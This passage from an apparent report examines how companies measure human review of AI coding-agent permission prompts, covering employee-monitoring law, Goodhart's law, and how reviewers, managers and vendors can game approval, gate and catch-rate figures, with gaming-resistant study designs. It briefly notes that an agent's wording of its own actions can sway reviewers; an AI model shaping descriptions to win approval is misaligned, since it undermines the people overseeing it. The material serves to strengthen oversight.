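In the European Union, a record of how quickly a named employee approves prompts is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The employer needs a specific purpose and a legal basis for collecting it. It must tell employees what it collects and why, and keep no more than the purpose requires. A company that turned on telemetry to track costs can't simply reuse the records to decide who gets a bonus. Replacing names with pseudonyms reduces the risk, but the records remain personal data for an employer that can reverse the process.

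The United Kingdom kept a similar law after leaving the EU. The country's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023), tells employers to use the least intrusive monitoring that achieves their purpose and to explain it in a way workers can easily understand. If the monitoring is likely to put workers' rights at high risk, the employer must first carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them. Workers can also ask to see what the employer has collected about them.

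Employers usually can't rely on reviewers' consent to justify monitoring them. According to *Watching employers watching their workers*, by the law firm BCLP, the ICO considers consent unlikely to be a suitable basis because of the imbalance of power between employer and worker. A developer who fears for their job can't freely refuse. Employers more often rely on their legitimate interests, such as preventing costly mistakes, which they must weigh against the effect on staff.

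These rules don't prohibit planted errors. An employer can tell developers that some prompts are tests, what it will record and who will see the results, without identifying the test prompts. If planted errors are enough to measure where review attention goes, continuous screen recording would be much harder to justify.

In Germany, employees also have a collective right under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, which gives their elected works council a say over technical systems that monitor behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long applied this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT through private accounts, partly because the employer couldn't see their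 data. An export that sends each developer's approvals to a company dashboard gives the employer that kind of access, so a German company with a works council should expect to negotiate before turning it on.

The high-risk category in the EU's AI Act includes AI systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, so a model that scores how attentively people review could fall under it. The Act also bans systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Its introductory text excludes fatigue from the definition of emotion, so the ban wouldn't cover a system that detects tiredness from eye movements. Such a system would still need a justification under the GDPR.

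The United States has no general federal equivalent to the GDPR. Federal law restricts the interception of communications, but its exceptions, including one for consent, leave employers wide freedom to monitor work systems. Some states add duties, such as New York, which requires employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring, and California, which gives employees of larger businesses rights to know about and access their data. An American company can therefore often start recording individual review times with little more than a notice. If a multinational pools its data, the individual records may come mostly from its American staff, whose habits and workloads may differ from their European colleagues'.

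### Individual records or team totals

Accountability is the simplest argument for individual records. If someone approved a mistaken payment of $200,000, the company needs to know who approved it, what the prompt displayed and how many other prompts that person had answered that day. These records may protect the reviewer by showing that the prompt left out the amount.

Individual records also help to detect fatigue. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers couldn't show whether people tired or the less careful ones reached more prompts. Following the same people over time would distinguish between these explanations, which a team total can't do.

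Ranking people is a much weaker use because a score based on a handful of planted errors mostly reflects luck, as it does for airport screeners. A team's pooled results can still be useful. Suppose 20 developers see five planted errors each, with half of all the errors placed early in a session and half late. If the team catches 40% of the early ones and 15% of the late ones, the difference is nearly three standard errors. The company would then have good evidence that it should shorten sessions or send fewer prompts, without singling anyone out.

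Monitoring reviewers can also harm their work. The Liechtenstein National Administration's *Monitoring of the employees* tells employers not to use systems designed to monitor behaviour at work, and warns that monitoring damages employees' mental health and performance. It gives no figures, and airports have long measured individual screeners, but a developer may still fear that someone will judge a reasonable two-second approval without knowing what came before it.

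For most purposes, companies need only records under pseudonyms, and managers need to see only team totals. The pseudonyms let an analyst compare a person's early and late decisions. The company would keep the list of names separately and open it only after a serious incident, under rules that staff know in advance. Totals also need a minimum team size, because people can sometimes work out a missing figure. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, which reveals that the one remaining conversation was high. Similarly, in a team of four, anyone who knows three colleagues' results can work out the fourth from the total.

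## How the measures can be gamed, and what makes that harder

Reporting only team totals takes pressure off individuals, but a manager whose bonus depends on a total still has a reason to improve it in whatever way is easiest. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem after the British government tried to control inflation with targets for the money supply. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

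The link between a measure and what it tracks may be genuine before anyone rewards the measure. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that such a link depends on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. Developers who take longer over a permission prompt may well read more of it today. If their employer starts to reward long waits, some will leave the prompt open while they do something else, and waiting time will no longer be a sign of reading.

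### Who could improve each number

Most of the measures have at least one person or company that could improve the number without improving the review:

| Measure | Who could improve it | How | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Reviewers | Leave the prompt open | Plausible |
| Override rate | Reviewers | Reject harmless actions to meet a quota | Plausible; documented for a quota on using AI |
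| Comments per review | Reviewers | Leave comments with no content | Plausible as a deliberate tactic |
| Gate rate for high-stakes actions | Managers | Relabel actions as low-stakes | Documented for ambulance calls |
| Time per approval | Managers | Bundle many actions into one approval | Plausible |
| Catch rate on planted errors | Managers | Warn the reviewers | Documented at airports |
| Share of actions reviewed | Vendors | Choose the denominator, or count an automated reviewer | Plausible |

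The documented cases come from outside agent oversight, mostly from fields that have had such targets for much longer.

Reviewers given a quota of rejections might game it, as some employees have gamed quotas on AI use. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a medical-device company in China that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Those who repeatedly fell short faced a fine. Among employees who used the assistant at all, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Activity surged towards the end of each month. The researchers had the text of every query and found that 31% were repeats or had nothing to do with work. Amazon has also told engineers to stop inflating their AI use to look productive, according to Tom's Hardware (*Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*).

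If a company required developers to reject 3% of prompts, a developer one rejection short on the last day of the month could refuse a harmless file search. That would count the same as stopping a dangerous deletion, so an analyst would need to see what the developer refused and when.

Timestamps can also reveal gaming. In the early 2000s, the government in England ranked ambulance services partly on whether they reached 75% of potentially life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how inspectors looked for altered records. They fitted a trend to the response times recorded between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes, then used it to predict how many should fall between 8:01 and 9:00. If the actual number was lower, this suggested that staff had recorded late responses as being on time. Around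 a third of services had "corrected" times by hand.

A company that required ten seconds on every high-stakes prompt could run a similar check around the ten-second mark. But an odd pattern isn't proof of cheating. One ambulance service's data had a spike at every minute because staff rounded the times they entered.

Comment counts are a poor measure of review even when nobody is trying to game them. Many comments people leave on agent-written pull requests are instructions to an AI tool. Duma and colleagues excluded these and messages to other automated tools, and classed the remaining 7,175 comments as human review. But that category still includes notes such as "lgtm" (looks good to me), "done" and "thanks". They had tried to separate such notes from real feedback, but the labellers disagreed too often. A team could therefore double its count of human comments without evaluating any more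 code.

Reviews by the person who ran the agent cause a similar difficulty. A project can raise its rate of independent review considerably just by counting this person as independent, as the figures from Agarwal and colleagues showed.

Managers can change a measure without changing what reviewers do. At Ana and Ben's company, the gate showed a person 50 of the 100 high-stakes actions. If a manager relabelled the other 50 as routine, the gate rate for high-stakes actions would rise from 50% to 100%, even though those 50 would still run unseen.

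English ambulance services were each free to decide which calls were life-threatening, and the share of calls in that category varied fivefold between services. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues chose the category to suit the target, though inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. A government audit in 2006 found that some services had changed a call's urgency after the job to fit the time they had taken. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) describes similar problems with hospital waiting-time targets.

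Bundling is harder to judge, because reviewing related actions together can make sense. Suppose a developer approves actions one at a time and spends 10 seconds on each. If the manager combines 20 actions into one approval and the developer spends a minute on it, the time per approval rises sixfold, but the time per action falls from 10 seconds to 3.

Vendors choose the denominators of the figures they publish. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, the automated reviewer checked all 720 that needed a decision, and three reached the user. A vendor could report this as review of 100% of the actions that needed it, 7.2% of all actions, or 0.03% of all actions if only human review counts. OpenAI published the separate counts, so readers can work out all three percentages. A vendor that published only the 100% would hide that software did nearly all of the reviewing.

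Training can unintentionally distort a measure, as in the feedback loop Mitchell and colleagues describe, where developers train agents on users' approval. An agent's description of its own action can also influence the reviewer. Research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* links how agents describe pull requests to how people engage with the requests and whether projects merge them.

### How an allow rule changes the approval rate

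The approval rate can also change when reviewers behave as before. Suppose a team of developers answers 1,000 prompts a month. They approve all 800 requests to run harmless tests. The other 200 prompts include 20 wrong actions. The developers reject 16 of the wrong actions and 14 harmless ones, so the approval rate is 97%.

The team then adds an allow rule for the tests, which removes 800 prompts. The developers make the same decisions about the remaining 200, but the approval rate is now 170 out of 200, or 85%. Anyone comparing the two months might conclude that the team had become five times as strict.

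A broader rule would cover the tests and 50 of the other actions, including 10 wrong ones. Without the rule, the developers would have rejected 8 of those 10 and 2 of the 40 harmless ones.

| | No rule | Rule for tests only | Broader rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts shown | 1,000 | 200 | 150 |
| Prompts rejected | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 85% | 87% |
| Catch rate when shown | 80% | 80% | 80% |
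| End-to-end catch rate | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Rejections ÷ the original 1,000 actions | 3% | 3% | 2% |

With the broader rule, the team stops half as many wrong actions, but the approval rate is still ten points lower than at the start, which looks like closer scrutiny. Dividing by the original 1,000 actions avoids this mistake. In practice, fewer prompts might also leave the developers more alert, a real improvement that the catch rate would show but the approval rate might not.

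### A study design that resists gaming

A company that wants to know whether its developers give more attention to higher-stakes actions should fix its denominators before anyone looks at the data, so that managers can't improve the result by changing what is counted. For Claude Code, a good denominator is the number of actions that would have produced a prompt in Manual mode, whether a person, a rule or an automated reviewer decided on them. This requires logging enough detail to identify those actions. The main weakness is that the product may change during the study, as Claude Code did when auto mode became the default. The company can then report the old and new figures side by side for a while, along with the raw counts.

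Someone outside the reviewed team should label the stakes, without seeing who approved each action or how it turned out. If two people each label the same 2,000 actions at a minute per action, the work takes about 67 hours in total. Outsiders will make some mistakes because they lack context, and may not know, for example, that what looks like the live customer database is a copy. The team should be able to object, but the company should keep the original labels and publish how many were raised and how many were lowered. If nearly all the changed labels were lowered, readers have reason to be suspicious.

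Reporting measures in pairs makes it harder to improve one at the expense of another:

| Measure | Report it with | What the pair can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Share of actions that produced a prompt | Allow rules that removed prompts |
| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | People who reject almost everything |
| Time per approval | Actions per approval | Bundling |
| Gate rate | Prompts per reviewer per day | A gate that wears reviewers out |

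The last pair matters because sending more actions to a person always raises the gate rate, even when the extra prompts make the reviewer less reliable, as in Turan's model. Bevan and Hamblin similarly recommend pairing ambulance response times with the share of cardiac-arrest patients whose circulation returns. If response times fell but that share did not rise, someone should ask how the times had improved. Pairs are easy to calculate when the company already has both measures, but they are harder to explain than a single score, and a determined manager may be able to game both measures.

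Unannounced planted errors directly test whether reviewers catch mistakes, but a precise estimate requires many test prompts, and someone has to write commands that suit the task in progress. Developers may know that the tests exist, but not which prompts are tests.

Undercover tests fail if information about the testers or their methods leaks. Between August 2003 and May 2004, staff at San Francisco International Airport tracked undercover testers with cameras and on foot, then sent the testers' descriptions to the checkpoints they were approaching. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006), this stopped after an employee refused to pass on the descriptions and urged managers to step in. Defense Daily reports that officials also compromised tests at several US airports in 2006 by disclosing the testers'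 methods.

Organisations that test themselves may get flattering results even without a leak. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, was using local role players to run about 6,500 covert tests a year, according to *Aviation Security*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. GAO told Congress that an independent contractor's tests indicated that the TSA's data probably overstated how well screeners performed. The TSA was still looking for the cause, so this isn't evidence of cheating, but it is a good reason for a company to have outsiders repeat some of its tests.

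Missing results need checking too. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of US airports reported no results from the fake weapons that software adds to X-ray images. The TSA blamed a change of equipment. If a company ignored such gaps, a team could easily leave out a bad month.

Expert re-review covers actions that planted prompts can't, including those that ran without a request for approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which people agreed with the AI, and asking reviewers to explain agreement as well as disagreement. Experts can check these reasons, but writing them slows every approval, and a reviewer can paste the same sentence each time. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends combining figures like this with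 reviews of individual cases.

The company should draw the sample at random, with extra high-stakes actions. Suppose two engineers each spend five minutes on each of 300 high-stakes actions that ran without a prompt, which takes 50 hours, and find no mistakes. If 1% of such actions were wrong, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably below 1%. There could still be almost 200 mistakes among 20,000 similar actions. The engineers may also miss the same kinds of mistakes as the original reviewers.

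Yu and colleagues suggest a check for code review that takes less work, in which someone re-examines long runs of approvals by the same person. This would work less well for permission prompts. At a 97% approval rate, even a careful reviewer has about a 22% chance of approving 50 prompts in a row, so long runs would be common. A careless reviewer could also break up a run by rejecting something harmless.

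Finally, the company can trace later incidents back to the actions that caused them and record whether a person, a rule or an automated reviewer allowed each action. This bases the study on real harm, but it takes investigators' time, serious incidents are rare, and some mistakes are never discovered.

Incident counts also depend on definitions. In 2004, the TSA had 28 types of security incident. If a passenger set off an alarm and the screener failed to resolve it, staff could record either a breach by the passenger or a mistake by the screener. TSA managers said this ambiguity led to wide differences between airports. If an agent refunds customers twice, one team might record a software bug and another a failure of review. The company needs to set rules for such cases in advance, and someone outside the team should apply them.

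It is hard to decide how much pressure to put on employees over their results. When branches of a medical-device company halved their query quota, the average employee sent 29 fewer queries a month, and about 90% of the drop was in repeated or off-task queries. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%, which suggests that trying to meet the higher quota had taken time away from useful work.

The ambulance services' results support applying more pressure. Only three English services met the eight-minute target in the year before the public rankings began, but 26 of 31 met it by 2004–05. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland adopted the target without rankings and reached fewer than 60% of the calls it covered in time. The inspectors estimated that altering recorded times had raised a service's figure by at most 6%, while the reported improvements were as large as 20%. Altered times alone therefore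 can't explain the reported improvements, but the real gain is uncertain because the estimate doesn't cover calls put in the wrong category. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that performance measures change behaviour mainly when poor results threaten an organisation's reputation, and that the measures must be designed to counter gaming.

The company could hold teams that oversee agents accountable for the share of planted errors they catch, provided outsiders run the tests and the company reports the teams' false-alarm rate alongside it. Approval rates and waiting times are much easier to manipulate, so the company should use them to decide where to look more closely and should not base bonuses on them.
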